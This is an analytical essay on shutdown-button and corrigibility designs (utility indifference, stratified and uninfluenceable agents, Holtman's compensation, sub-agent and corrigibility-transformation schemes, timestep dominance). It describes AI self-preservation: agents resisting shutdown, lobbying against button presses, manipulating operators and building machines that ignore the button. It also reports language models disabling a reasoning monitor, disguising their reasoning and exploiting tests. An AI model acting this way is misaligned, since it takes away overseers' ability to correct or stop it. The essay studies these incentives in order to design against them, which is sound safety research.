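Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss where u is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. An agent that only watches the toss expects 5. It could also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, which makes E[u | not T] equal to 10, so the agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, and the agent then shuts down.

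Fallenstein's version replaces the coin with a lottery ticket and the arm with a device that has the button pressed unless the ticket wins. If the ticket has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a prize worth 1000, the plan scores 1000, although the ticket is worth 1 on average. Yudkowsky calls such a scheme an infinite improbability drive. In the lottery schemes described earlier, the agent had to control which attempts fail, but here it only has to control when people try, and designers can hardly take that control away from an agent that works among people.

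The distortion again follows from Bayes' rule. For any history h before the attempt,

P(h | not T) = P(h) · P(not T | h) / P(not T).

The agent overweights the histories after which people are unusually likely to leave it alone, and it can gain from this without complete control. Suppose that a world without an attempt is worth 12 after good luck and 8 after bad luck, that each is equally likely, and that people make an attempt 30% of the time in both cases. The plan scores 10. If the agent behaves so that people never try after good luck and try 60% of the time after bad luck, the score rises to (0.5 × 12 + 0.2 × 8) / 0.7, or about 10.9. The overall rate of attempts is still 30%, so somebody counting the presses would see no change.

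An agent that can't reach its own button can commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it has bad luck, so that people press the button for it. This violates the third requirement. The agent also violates the second, because it gains by removing anything that would cause a press after good luck. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the programmers would shut the agent down on hearing news that the agent considers very good, so the agent has an incentive to modify them. The theorem that the agent won't pay to change the probability of a press still holds, because the agent gains from the connection between presses and luck rather than from the probability itself.

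Matching worlds by their history helps less here than it did with the failure event. Soares and colleagues note that an agent with many actions and observations would need separate correction terms for every partial history. If it had already seen its ticket lose, its compensation would depend only on unpressed worlds in which the ticket had also lost. But in the coin example the toss and the press arrive in one observation, so no earlier history separates heads from tails. A quantum element can also give every history a small chance of failure, whereas nobody can guarantee that people will sometimes decline to press after every history. If they always press after some history, the average for that history is undefined. Even when some people don't press, they may differ from those who do in ways the agent hasn't observed, perhaps because only those who press have found a fault in its work.

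### What the failure event buys

The helper example in the comments on *Double indifference is better indifference* allows a direct comparison of the two standards. It began when a reader suspected that Armstrong's agent could profit by pressing the button only when it had received the largest possible amount of resources. Armstrong replied that it couldn't, because it would receive separate compensation for each amount. The reader then changed the example so that the agent would never see the amount.

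In the new version, the helper makes paperclips while the agent sleeps. It receives from 1 to 10 units, with each number equally likely, and makes one paperclip from each unit. Pressing the button changes the agent's goal to staples, and the helper then makes 42 staples. If the agent never presses the button, it expects 5.5 paperclips.

Suppose the helper presses the button when it receives 5 units or fewer. The unpressed cases then have 6 to 10 units, so E[u | not T] is 8. With the no-attempt comparison, the compensation for a press is 8 − 42 = −34, so every pressed case also counts for 42 − 34 = 8. The plan scores 8 regardless of the number of staples.

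Armstrong's scheme scores a press by the number of clips the helper makes when the press fails, which is 3 on average. So the plan scores 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5.

| When the helper presses | No-attempt comparison | Failed-attempt comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| With 1 to 5 units | 8 | 5.5 |
| With 1 to 9 units | **10** | 5.5 |

The right-hand column stays at the honest average because the chance of failure doesn't depend on how many units the helper received. The failed presses are therefore a fair sample of all presses, and the agent can't use the button to keep its bad luck out of the average.

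In the example, this appears to have no drawback because nobody minds when a press fails. Suppose instead that people who see a press fail raid the workshop and halve its output. A failed press is then worth 1.5 on average, and the middle policy scores 4.75 in the right-hand column but still scores 8 in the left-hand column. The failed-attempt standard gives the agent accurate odds for everything before the press but exaggerates what people do afterwards. Under the no-attempt standard, people's reactions no longer matter much, but the agent can skew the odds used to score it in its own favour.

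Making the failure rarer may also distort the agent's beliefs when it conditions on failure. In a comment on Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), Paul Christiano warned that conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs, such as sceptical hypotheses. An agent might give a tiny probability to living in a simulation whose operators like to block signals. If a genuine quantum block is even less likely, then a failed attempt is mostly evidence of the simulation, and the agent plans as if it lives in one. A chance of one in a billion is probably safer in this respect than the one in 10^100 in Fallenstein's bet.

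### Intervening on the attempt

Soares and colleagues compared the coin-and-arm behaviour to evidential decision theory, which ranks an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem and left the details to later work.

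The obvious way to do this is to replace E[u | not T] with E[u | do(not T)]. A lottery ticket is then worth 1 again and the helper expects 5.5 clips, because the agent learns nothing about luck from the intervention. A comment under *Double indifference is better indifference* describes this as a close relative of Armstrong's scheme, except that this agent plans as if something will magically prevent the press, while Armstrong's agent plans as if the press will fail.

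Like Armstrong's coin, though, this intervention doesn't change people's reasons for pressing the button. Someone who was determined to press it but didn't is likely to try again or look for a way to unplug the agent, so the agent still has a reason to manage that person's reactions.

Designers could move the intervention back to the decision to press. The agent would then plan as if people would stay content whatever it did, so it would have no reason to hide its mistakes or manage anybody's reaction. But it would also have no reason to avoid alarming people, and it would do openly harmful things, expecting nobody to mind. That might be tolerable if people could always press in time. The agent would still bet at any odds that it would never receive v, as Armstrong conceded about his own design in the same comments.

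The distinction between conditioning and intervening caused some confusion when Armstrong turned to the humans' choice. In the first draft of his post on stratified indifference, he attributed infinite improbability drives to "causal" counterfactuals. Taylor objected that the drives come from the conditional version, and Armstrong removed the reference.

### What humans would have chosen

*Simplified explanation of stratification* introduces Armstrong's remedy with an example about a piece of paper. Humans have written on it whether the AI should maximise u or v, and the AI will read it in an hour. The AI's goal is whichever function is written there at that time. The AI can write on the paper first, and it will usually want to, because one of the two functions will be easier to satisfy.

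Armstrong proposed making the goal depend on what would have been written on the paper if the AI had taken a default action, ∅, which he generally pictures as the AI turning itself off and doing nothing. The AI then gains nothing by overwriting the paper, since that doesn't change what would have been written there under ∅.

To score an action a, the AI first supposes that it takes the default. Some background conditions would then lead humans to choose u, and others would lead them to choose v. The AI sorts the possibilities into these two groups and keeps everything that its own action can't affect, such as the characters of the people involved or the result of a lottery draw. It then replaces the default with a and works out the consequences in each group. Possibilities from the first group are scored by u and those from the second by v, even if a makes the humans choose differently. The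 result is the stratified expected utility:

E_s(a) = P(humans choose u | ∅) · E_∅,u[u | a] + P(humans choose v | ∅) · E_∅,v[v | a].

The subscripts show which group of background conditions the AI is averaging over. Taylor asked how the AI could do this when u seems to depend on its action. Armstrong replied that only the *choice* of u depends on the action. The function u is a way of scoring worlds, and the AI can apply it whether or not anybody chooses it.

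Armstrong describes this as a flow of probability. When the AI moves from the default to another action, some probability flows from worlds where humans choose u to worlds where they choose v, and some flows the other way. Earlier repairs adjusted only for the net flow, which left them open to lotteries. Stratification traces each flow back to the worlds it came from.

The formula contains no failed attempt. A signal could still fail by accident, but only with its ordinary, tiny probability, so the AI has no special interest in how people would react to the failure.

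### A lottery with one chance in ten

In Armstrong's test case, the AI doesn't yet know whether humans will choose u or v, and thinks each is equally likely. It can force either choice. It also holds a lottery ticket with a 0.1 chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the AI uses the money to raise whichever function the humans have chosen to 1. Otherwise u stays at 0 and v at 0.5.

Under the default, u is worth 0.1 if humans choose it. If they choose v, it is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The average is 0.325.

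Armstrong's set-up gives the expected utility of v as 0.525, but a commenter pointed out that it should be 0.275, which is half of 0.55. The average of v over all worlds is 0.525, but that includes worlds where humans choose u, and v doesn't count in those. The 0.275 figure also fits the rest of the example, since u contributes 0.05 and 0.05 + 0.275 = 0.325.

The AI's trick is to make humans choose u if the ticket wins and v if it loses. Then u is worth 1 in every world where humans choose u. If compensation raises v to the same level, the trick scores 1. If the AI is compensated as if the chance of each choice were still one half, the trick scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Both scores are far above the 0.325 it gets by acting honestly.

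The stratified AI splits the cases by what humans would have chosen under the default. Where they would have chosen u, the ticket wins one time in ten and u is worth 0.1, as before. Where they would have chosen v, a winning ticket makes them choose u instead, and the AI later spends the money on u, so v is worth 0.5, not 0.55. The trick scores 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the AI prefers the default.

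The same method gives scores for forcing one choice outright, which Armstrong didn't calculate:

| Action | Scored by the function humans end up choosing | Stratified score |
|---|---|---|
| Take the default | 0.325 | **0.325** |
| Force u | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Force v | **0.55** | 0.275 |
| Force u after a win and v after a loss | **0.55** | 0.3 |

The rule can score two actions differently even when their final figures match. Armstrong considers another action that raises u to 1 outright and leaves v at 0.5, while a separate process lowers the chance of humans choosing u to 0.1. As with the lottery trick, humans rarely choose u, u is worth 1 when they do, and v is worth 0.5 when they choose v. But this action's stratified score is 0.75, because it raises u even in worlds where humans go on to choose v, whereas the lottery trick only changes which worlds count.

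### The later self

All three forms of interference lose to the default because after the humans' choice the AI pursues the function they chose, which may not be the one its earlier self wanted. In the lottery trick, this mismatch occurs when the ticket wins and humans would have chosen v, which accounts for the loss of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025.

An AI that could bind its later self would avoid that loss. It could carry out the trick and still arrange for the winnings to go to v in the cases where humans would have chosen v. The trick, the default, and forcing either choice would then all score 0.325. The "urge towards non-interference" that Armstrong attributes to the design therefore depends on the AI being unable to control what it will do later.

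Armstrong acknowledged that the agent isn't reflectively stable, meaning it would rewrite itself if it could. Its present formula follows the choice humans would have made, while its later self follows the choice they actually make. He added that compensating the agent for the change of goal could make it stable, but the new method was supposed to replace such compensation. A commenter on *All the indifference designs*, his list of such methods, asked which of them an AI would keep if it had a button to remove them, and said they hadn't seen the question addressed.

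The agent also has no particular desire to preserve the means by which humans choose its goal, such as a button. It cares about what they would have chosen under the default, and it can find that out without the button. This gives it a reason to study its makers and try to learn accurately what they want, which the older forms of indifference do not.

### Ignoring the shutdown signal

Taylor's questions in the comments were about the shutdown problem. She pointed out that people have little reason to shut down an AI that does nothing, so the probability that they choose shutdown under the default is close to zero. The second term of the formula is then negligible, and the AI maximises u whatever its makers do.

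In the running example, this is worse than the fault that stratification was meant to fix. Suppose the agent's work creates a 0.3 chance that people make an attempt, they would never have tried if it had stayed idle, and a successful change leaves u worth 1. The plan scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3. Giving up 0.5 to cut the chance of an attempt to 0.05 raises the score to 9.05. Each percentage point cut from that chance is worth 0.09 to the agent, compared with 0.04 under Armstrong's original compensation. If the agent can disregard the signal, it will do that instead.

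Taylor then supposed that some humans are "impatient" and would shut down even an idle AI, while "patient" ones would leave it alone. The AI's task is to find out which kind it is dealing with and to shut down if they are impatient. It uses what people do while it is working only as evidence of how patient they are. She concluded that in some cases it will ignore the shutdown signal, and Armstrong confirmed that this matched his model.

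Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten is impatient and always presses the button. If the AI behaves so mildly that only 1% of patient people press, there is about a 92% chance that someone who presses is impatient, and the AI has a strong reason to shut down. If it behaves so alarmingly that everybody presses, that probability stays at 10%. The AI therefore gives a press the least weight when its behaviour has given people the best reason to press.

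Ignoring such signals makes some sense when the AI has tricked people into pressing, because the press doesn't show what they wanted and ignoring it removes the reward for the trick. But the formula doesn't distinguish people who press because the AI deceived them from people who press because it did something terrible, because neither group would have pressed if it had done nothing.

*Simplified explanation of stratification* raises the same difficulty with the example of the piece of paper. The AI goes by the new text if the writers would have changed their minds anyway, and by the old text if they changed their minds because they saw the AI behave badly. Armstrong wanted the AI to accept what people learn from its behaviour and disregard what it manipulates them into believing, but he doubted that the causal graph alone could distinguish the two.

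A commenter proposed that an AI helps people learn the right goal if it brings them sooner to the answer their beliefs would settle on without interference. After talking with Armstrong, the commenter added that he had something else in mind, which was that the AI's behaviour might change the answer for the better. The proposed test would count such a change as interference. It also ignores interference by anyone other than the AI, and is meaningless if humanity dies out before people's beliefs settle.

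### Choosing a default and imagining it

The default can be something other than idleness, even something the designers wouldn't want to see. Armstrong's example of a really bad default is taking people apart to see what they prefer. If the preferences revealed in this way would clearly condemn the procedure, the AI wouldn't carry it out. It would leave people intact and try to work out what the procedure would have shown. Armstrong also suggested two other defaults. One is an intensive study of human values, so that the AI would pursue the values a pure researcher would have found. The other is a separate event that keeps the AI from being turned on at all.

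A default that resembles ordinary work would bring some shutdowns back into the formula. But the default work would have provoked these shutdowns, and they might have little to do with what the AI is doing when somebody tries to press the button.

One reader thought that the default was unnecessary because the AI could treat the present text of the paper as fixed and choose a whole strategy on that basis. Armstrong agreed that strategies were better than single actions, but argued that the AI needs a default to discover which facts determine its goal. If the AI does nothing, the text of the paper determines its goal, whereas under some other action a human might decide the goal later and the paper would be irrelevant.

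Even with a good default, the AI has to work out what people would have done in a situation that never arose, and ordinary statistics may not be enough. *Causal graphs and counterfactuals* (2016) illustrates the problem with two yes-or-no variables that agree three times out of four. Applied to the button, this could mean that people press one time in four if the AI is idle and three times in four if it is working. If somebody presses while the AI is working, these frequencies may not settle whether that person would have pressed if it had been idle.

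At least two accounts of human behaviour fit these figures. Perhaps three quarters of people press only if the AI works, and the rest press only if it is idle. In that case, nobody who pressed while it was working would have pressed if it had been idle, and the AI should ignore the signal. Alternatively, half of people press only if the AI works, a quarter always press and a quarter never do. Then a third of those who pressed while it was working would also have pressed if it had been idle. The two accounts give the same rate of presses as each other when the AI works, and also when it is idle, so we couldn't tell from any record of presses which one is true.

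Armstrong later added a solution to the same post. It confines all randomness to background variables, which determine everything else. This makes the counterfactual well defined once the designers have chosen a model. But it gives them no basis for choosing between the two accounts, and the AI's response to a shutdown signal depends on that choice.

### From stratified to uninfluenceable agents

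By 2017 Armstrong had restated the idea in terms of learning. *Uninfluenceable agents* starts with an agent that cannot influence how it learns its goal. That goal would have to depend only on an outside fact the agent cannot control, so that any uncertainty about the goal comes from uncertainty about how the world was at the start. A goal that people wrote on a piece of paper an hour ago meets this condition, but a goal that will be on the paper in an hour does not, because the agent may change what is written there before then.

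He also showed how to turn a process of the second kind into one of the first. The agent uses everything it has observed to estimate how the world began, and then works out what humans would have chosen from that starting point if it had followed the default policy. For a starting state s, a history h and a default policy π₀, the probability that it gives to v is

Σ P(s | h) · P(humans choose v | s, π₀), summed over all starting states s.

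The agent's actions can improve its knowledge of s but can't change s. Armstrong noted that this is equivalent to the old stratified agents.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call this method the policy counterfactual and prove that the resulting event is unriggable, because neither factor in the sum depends on the policy the agent follows. In their concert example, the robot's bar reward depends on whether a customer *would* have a wristband if the robot always checked IDs. The robot would score −1 if it actually followed that default, since it loses a point for each check, but it only has to imagine following it. It gives wristbands and drinks to the people it believes are adults, and it gains nothing by handing out false wristbands.

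A customer's age is a settled fact, so it doesn't matter that the ID check is imaginary. But a decision to change an agent's goal is often a response to what the agent has just done. In the patient and impatient example, an agent that gives impatience a probability of 10% after a press will maximise 0.9u + 0.1v, although the person who pressed the button asked for v.

Armstrong and O'Rourke themselves acknowledge that the policy counterfactual is not useful if humans are to control the agent in the actual world. For that purpose they return to the causal counterfactual, in which the agent cares about rare events that it can't distinguish from a real choice. The button jamming is one of those events, and people who push it will still notice that nothing happens.

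## What later designs assume about an attempt that fails

Armstrong made the failed attempt a real but very rare event. Most later designs have no such event, but they still need a way to score a change of goal. Several use a hypothetical world in which the agent keeps its old goal after people have tried to replace it. Whether the agent prepares for angry or persistent people depends on what those people do in that world.

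### Keeping the old goal after a press

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman's 2019 paper, calculates the compensation at the moment of the press. Let x be the complete state of the world just after somebody has pressed the button. The agent then receives

V_u(x) − V_v(x),

where V_u(x) is what an agent with goal u could expect from x onwards, and V_v(x) is what an agent with goal v could expect. Holtman explains the first term informally as what the agent would have achieved if nobody had pressed the button. But the formula starts from x, and in x somebody has pressed it. The agent is therefore compensated as if it kept u in a world where people have just told it to stop. This is a try-but-fail world without the failure event.

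Holtman tested the formula in a simulation of a car factory that runs for 25 steps. In each step the agent can build 10 petrol cars or 10 electric cars. A petrol car is worth 2 before people press the button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car is always worth 1. People press the button at the end of step 6 unless the agent interferes by building only 9 petrol cars and using the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without compensation, if each act of lobbying could delay the press by one step, the agent put it off until the end of the factory's life. With compensation, the agent never lobbied at any of the five levels of lobbying power compared, which ranged from 0.2 to 5 steps per act.

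Because x includes everything that has happened so far, the agent can't use the button to keep bad luck out of the average. Holtman checked this with a gamble that yields 20 cars if the agent wins, but yields none and makes a small arm press the button if it loses. An agent that cares only about the number of cars should accept when its chance of winning is above one half.

| Chance of winning | No compensation | Formula of Soares and colleagues | Holtman's formula |
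|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Declines | Gambles | Declines |
| 0.4 | Declines | Gambles | Declines |
| 0.5 | Declines | Gambles | Indifferent |
| 0.6 | Declines | Gambles | Gambles |
| 0.7 | Gambles | Gambles | Gambles |

In another run, the agent plans entirely as if the button press will change nothing. At step 6, it stops production to build a better assembly line that can make 20 petrol cars per step, even though it can predict that people will press the button at the end of that step. It never builds a car on the new line. Holtman describes the first term of the formula as creating a virtual universe in which the agent does get to use the line.

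### When the people in the simulation react

The simulated people do nothing after they press the button, so V_u(x) includes no retaliation. Suppose instead that they halve the output of any petrol line still running after the press. In the imagined world, each later step is worth 10 to the agent instead of 20. If the agent lobbies at step 6, it loses one car, worth 2, and delays the press by one step. The delay gives it one more step at 20 instead of 10, a gain worth 9 at the simulation's discount rate of 10% per step. So the agent lobbies, and at the next step it has the same reason to lobby again.

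This case is my extension of the simulation, but it is consistent with Holtman's proof. The proof shows that the agent acts exactly like a u-maximiser until the press, and a u-maximiser whose goal could never change would lobby here too. In arguing that the agent leaves the button alone, Holtman assumes that u gives it no separate reason to interfere. Even a small reason is enough, since in the simulation the agent presses or disables the button if doing so would raise one step's production by 1%, but leaves it alone if doing so would reduce production by 1%.

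The proof also assumes that if the agent acts the same way, the rest of the world responds identically whichever goal is stored in the agent's core. This excludes cases where people read the agent's code and respond to finding the old goal still there, but it allows them to respond to seeing petrol cars leave the factory.

Making the button more reliable wouldn't solve this problem. Holtman suggests, for example, that a control centre regularly send the agent signed permission to keep using u, and that the agent treat silence as a press. A cut wire would then trigger the change of goal instead of blocking it, which would prevent many real failures. But the agent would still calculate its compensation by imagining that the messages had stopped and it had kept u anyway.

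The agent can also exploit the imagined worlds. The second term of the formula is calculated for an agent whose core contains only v, but after a real press the core still contains the whole combined function. The agent can therefore build a device that looks for a core containing only v and sabotages electric car production if it finds one. The device lowers V_v(x), which raises the compensation, but never operates in the real factory. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage. In the simulation, the agent builds the device and then lobbies for an earlier press to collect the extra compensation sooner. Calculating both terms for an agent whose core is physically unchanged removes the incentive to build the device, but the first term still describes a world where people press the button and it has no effect.

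### Machines that listen to the button

Commenters on a forum post by Wentworth and Lorell (2024), *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, disagreed about whether Holtman's agent would build machines that resist shutdown. A defender of the design pointed to the simulation, where the basic version of the agent is indifferent between building a second petrol line that can be stopped and one that can't. Wentworth thought it would prefer the one that can't. He proposed a test in which the agent chooses once between a machine that makes petrol cars forever and a machine that switches to electric cars when somebody presses the button.

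I think each was right about a different machine. In the simulation, the second line stops only when the main agent sends it a signal. An agent that keeps u never sends one, so it loses nothing in the imagined world if the line can stop. Wentworth's machine responds to the button directly. In the imagined world somebody has pressed the button, so the machine switches and each car it makes is worth 1 instead of 2. The agent therefore prefers the machine that ignores the button.

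Holtman's full design adds a penalty of 10,000 for every step in which an agent with goal v couldn't expect to score at least 5. This should reverse the preference in Wentworth's test, since a machine that makes petrol cars forever would leave such an agent with only losses. Wentworth expected his objection to hold for the full design too, but was less confident.

### Two sub-agents with opposite assumptions

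Wentworth and Lorell divide the agent itself in two. One sub-agent maximises u and the other v, and unless they agree on an action, the agent takes a default one. Given what the agent has observed, they maximise

E[u | do(button unpressed)] and E[v | do(button pressed)].

Each sub-agent acts as though something outside the world will set the button in its favour, so both are willing to bet all their later influence on the button. Whichever is right controls the agent from then on. Until then, each can veto any plan it considers worse than the default. The v sub-agent would presumably veto building a machine that pursues u and resists shutdown.

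Setting the button to unpressed doesn't change what people want. In the running example, the u sub-agent still plans for a 0.3 chance that somebody pushes the button and finds that it doesn't move. It scores its plans as Armstrong's agent does, so it will propose the same preparations for failed attempts.

The v sub-agent will veto these preparations only if they leave v worse off than the default. Winning people's trust in advance may not affect v. Wentworth and Lorell would also give most of the bargaining power to the u sub-agent, so that the system does useful work. The veto may stop some preparations that Taylor worried about, but it isn't designed to.

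Wentworth and Lorell's own claim is narrower. They say the agent won't try to manipulate the button, because both sub-agents treat it as unaffected by anything else. They call this the least certain of their three main claims, because bets with outsiders who use ordinary probabilities might create an incentive to manipulate the button. They also acknowledge that the agent makes no effort to keep the button working or its operators alive.

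Their replies in the comments settle some objections but not others. One commenter imagined three equally likely scenarios. Nothing is at stake in the first two. In the third, the AI gains control of the button, which is worth 6 to u and −6 to v. If the AI leaves the button unpressed in the third scenario, the average of u over unpressed worlds rises from 0 to 3, and the average of v over pressed worlds rises from −3 to 0, so both sub-agents would seem to favour manipulating the button. They replied that these averages use ordinary conditioning. Under do(...), each sub-agent counts the third scenario whatever the AI does with the button there, so neither gains. The commenter accepted this.

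Another commenter raised Taylor's problem of bad bets. The suggested fix was to add a third sub-agent that has accurate beliefs and cares only about making money on the agent's internal bets, which would correct the agent's odds. But this sub-agent might bring back a reason to influence the button, and nobody in the discussion had an argument either way.

### Where to place the intervention

Another objection was that a sub-agent might have a reason to tamper with the signal that tells the agent whether somebody has pressed the button, because the sub-agent might be sure about the button but unsure about the signal. The reply was that both sub-agents want the signal to be accurate, because each expects the button to be in the position it wants.

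The objector argued that if designers instead apply do(...) to the signal, the agent will leave out the transmitter when it copies itself, because it plans as though the right signal will arrive even without one. Pressing the button would then have no effect on the copies.

Designers could also intervene on what people want. A commenter on *Stop button towards a causal solution*, a post about another causal design, imagined an AI that behaves terribly and, when its makers want to shut it down, locks the doors and shields its button. The AI gives weight only to a wish for shutdown produced by outside intervention, but its makers want to shut it down because they can see what it is doing. The commenter wasn't sure that this was a fair reading of the design. Still, the example shows the opposite danger to Taylor's, since such an agent would have a reason to disregard real anger.

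### Refusing an update at no cost

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, uses neither a rare event nor an outside intervention. The agent gets an extra choice with every action, which is whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives through an authorised channel while it acts. Its reward for taking action a in state s is

Q_u(s, a, refuse) + δ if it accepts updates,

and Q_u(s, a, refuse) if it refuses them. Q_u(s, a, refuse) is the total u the agent predicts if it takes action a, refuses any update, and goes on pursuing u. The bonus δ is any positive number. The agent cares only about its immediate reward, and it receives this after choosing an action but before carrying it out. The long-term consequences enter only through the prediction.

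Hudson illustrates the idea with an agent that wants to reach a target on a grid. A tile on the direct path may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off the path disables the tile. An ordinary agent that can refuse requests takes the direct path and refuses any request. An agent that can't refuse detours to push the button. If designers reward shutdown heavily enough, the agent may loop back over the tile to trigger a request. Hudson's formula scores the direct path as though the agent would refuse, so that path remains better than the detour. The bonus then makes accepting better than refusing, so the agent takes the direct path and lets people shut it down.

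The argument assumes that refusing an update leaves the agent as well off as if no one had attempted it. If so, the agent seems to have no reason to give anything up to prevent an update. But people may react to the refusal in ways that leave the agent worse off.

In the running example, suppose people respond to a refused update as they do to a failed one. The predicted values are then the same as for Armstrong's agent, 8.8 for working normally and 9.3 for averting attempts. The rewards for accepting updates are 8.8 + δ and 9.3 + δ, so the agent averts attempts and accepts the few updates that people still send. A larger bonus δ makes no difference because the agent gets it either way.

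This doesn't contradict Hudson's theorem that the transformed goal is corrigible, because the theorem counts a goal as corrigible if guaranteeing that it survives authorised updates would never change which actions are best. The definition therefore includes a try-but-fail world, in which the agent keeps its goal but everything else, including the people who sent the update, is as it was after the update. An agent that works to avoid those people's anger does so with or without the guarantee, so its goal still counts as corrigible.

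### What "prevented" can mean

The phrase "prevented at no cost" could describe three different worlds. In the first, people send an update and learn that the agent has refused it. In the second, something silently blocks the update and people believe that it worked. In the third, people carry on as if they had never wanted an update. The agent spends nothing on prevention in any of them, but the worlds create different incentives:

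| What people do after the update | Value to u | Value of the plan | What the agent gains by doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| React to the refusal | 6 | 8.8 | Averting attempts |
| Relax, believing that the update worked | 14 | 11.2 | Provoking attempts |
| Carry on as if they had never wanted one | 10 | 10 | Neither |

The formula itself describes the first world, since refusal is part of the action whose consequences the agent predicts. Hudson's performance results also assume that the agent's goal affects the world only through the agent's actions. Like Holtman's assumption, this rules out people inspecting the agent and finding the old goal, but still allows them to respond to a refusal or to what the agent does next.

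Hudson expects this assumption to fail in practice, probably to the agent's benefit, because people will be more willing to cooperate with an agent that accepts updates. That seems likely, but the agent's reward depends on what would happen if it refused, so the goodwill it would earn by accepting does not directly affect that reward.

Training can hide the reaction without removing it. Hudson proposes that an action that is supposed to accept updates should sometimes refuse them early in training, and less often as training goes on. The agent then learns what follows a refusal. If nothing follows one in training, the agent will predict that nothing ever does and behave as in the third row of the table. But an agent that learned about people from other sources could work out that they would shut it down. It would then behave as in the first row, though its goal had not changed.

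To remove the reaction permanently, designers would have to keep basing the prediction on a fictional world in which nobody minds a refusal, whatever the agent learns about real people. The earlier difficulty would then return, because an agent that plans for people who never mind a refusal has no reason to avoid alarming them.

A more drastic option is to keep shutdown attempts out of the agent's world model. Hudson describes *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) as defining a policy that pursues the original goal unless it receives a shutdown signal. According to Hudson, this requires a world model that contains neither the agent nor the shutdown signals. An agent with no concept of these signals can't prepare for one to fail, but it is hard to guarantee that an agent won't acquire the concept if it learns about its own situation.

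### What the experiments tested

Hudson trained small neural networks on a grid where an authorised tile sent a shutdown signal 90% of the time. A second, unauthorised tile could also shut the agent down, and each tile had its own button that disabled it. Each method had 64 training runs. In the two versions of the grid where the authorised signal could arrive, agents trained with the transformation accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs, which is about as often as possible. No other method got above 10%. Agents that had no way to refuse the signal often avoided it by pushing the button that disabled the authorised tile, in 63% and 80% of runs.

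In a second grid, the agent collected fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that would make it stop picking unripe fruit. In a version with plenty of fruit, the transformed agents accepted 98% of updates, while the standard ones refused 95%. Agents trained with a large reward for accepting updates accepted 96%, but they often passed up ripe fruit next to them to look for an update.

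These results show that the formula can be learned and that it works when nobody reacts to a refusal, as in both grids. A reaction would be easy to add to the first grid. If only the authorised tile is in the way, and people stop the agent by other means half the time after a refusal, an agent that refuses reaches the target by the direct path with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. With Hudson's discount rate of 5% per step, the formula would then favour pressing the button whenever the detour took no more than 11 extra steps. The agent would take that detour to disable the tile even though it had learned to accept every request.

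Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. In the prompt, Hudson told each model that a monitor would read its reasoning and shut it down before it could answer if the monitor detected an intention to exploit the tests. When the prompt gave the models the goal of passing the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, the rate fell to 1%. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%, but the models still exploited the tests in about nine cases out of ten.

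That is a large effect for a change of prompt, and the models did what the transformation is supposed to make them do, which is pursue a bad goal but let the monitor stop them. But as Hudson acknowledges, the experiment shows how well the models followed a description of the goal, not what they would do if the goal came from training. The experiment also attached no consequences to refusing shutdown, so it couldn't show whether a model would try to avoid such consequences.

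### Plans made for an agent that refuses

Even if nobody reacts to a refusal, the transformed agent chooses its actions as if it were going to refuse, and then accepts. This makes it vulnerable to Fallenstein's bet with the businessperson. An agent that refused the update would win the bet, so the transformed agent makes the bet, accepts the update and loses everything. Hudson's theorem that the transformation doesn't reduce performance covers only the period before somebody requests an update, and the loss comes afterwards.

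Hudson proposes an extension for machines that the agent builds. The agent can also refuse updates on their behalf, so it predicts their value as though they would never have to obey, and it has no reason to prefer disobedient ones. A penalty larger than any possible gain then discourages it from building incorrigible machines. This deals with the machine that monitors the button directly, provided the designers can list every action that creates an incorrigible machine. Hudson leaves a full definition of those actions to later work, but suggests that training a neural network on an incorrigible goal could serve as a rough test for now.

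### Comparing only equal lifespans

The agent in Thornley's design has no preference between being shut down earlier and later. It compares options separately for each possible shutdown time and never chooses one that is *timestep-dominated*, meaning that another option is at least as good given shutdown at every time and better given shutdown at at least one time.

Thornley gives an example with two options, Leave and Block, in a comment on Wentworth's forum post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. Leaving the button alone gives the agent 1 in the first step, while blocking it gives 0 but makes a second step more likely. The second step is worth 2 in both cases. If shutdown comes after one step, the agent compares 1 with 0, and if it comes after two steps, the agent compares 3 with 2. Leave is better in both comparisons, so the agent doesn't block the button, no matter how much more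 likely blocking would make a second step.

Wentworth worried that such an agent might still manipulate the button without changing how often people press it. It could cause a press in some worlds and prevent one in others, so that the unpressed worlds were better on average. He called this trammelling, and it resembles the earlier trick of making attempts coincide with bad luck. Thornley replied that trammelling can create a preference where the agent had none but can't reverse an existing one, and the agent already prefers Leave to Block. Wentworth was reasonably optimistic too, but thought a different decision rule might not be enough to avoid the problem.

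Thornley's agent treats a failed attempt differently from the agents in the other designs. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that people press the button after the first step, and that a press fails one time in a billion. Among the worlds where the agent survives, a press failed in about four in ten billion, and nobody pressed in the rest. If preparing for angry people lowers the agent's results by 0.5 no matter when shutdown comes, preparing is a dominated option and the agent won't do it.

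Once a press of the shutdown button is certain, the agent survives only if the press fails, so every comparison that assumes a later shutdown also assumes a try-but-fail world. Hudson criticizes Thornley's 2025 version for this, saying that it treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed.

Suppose that preparing doesn't affect the value of the first step but raises the value of the second from 2 to 5 after a failed press. Preparing is then equally good given shutdown after one step and better given shutdown after two, so the agent has to prepare, even though the chance of a second step is only one in a billion. If preparing reduces the value of the first step from 1 to 0.9, neither option dominates, and the rule allows both. Thornley argues that resisting shutdown always takes some time, energy or computing power. If so, the rule wouldn't require the agent to prepare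 in this case, but it would still allow it to.
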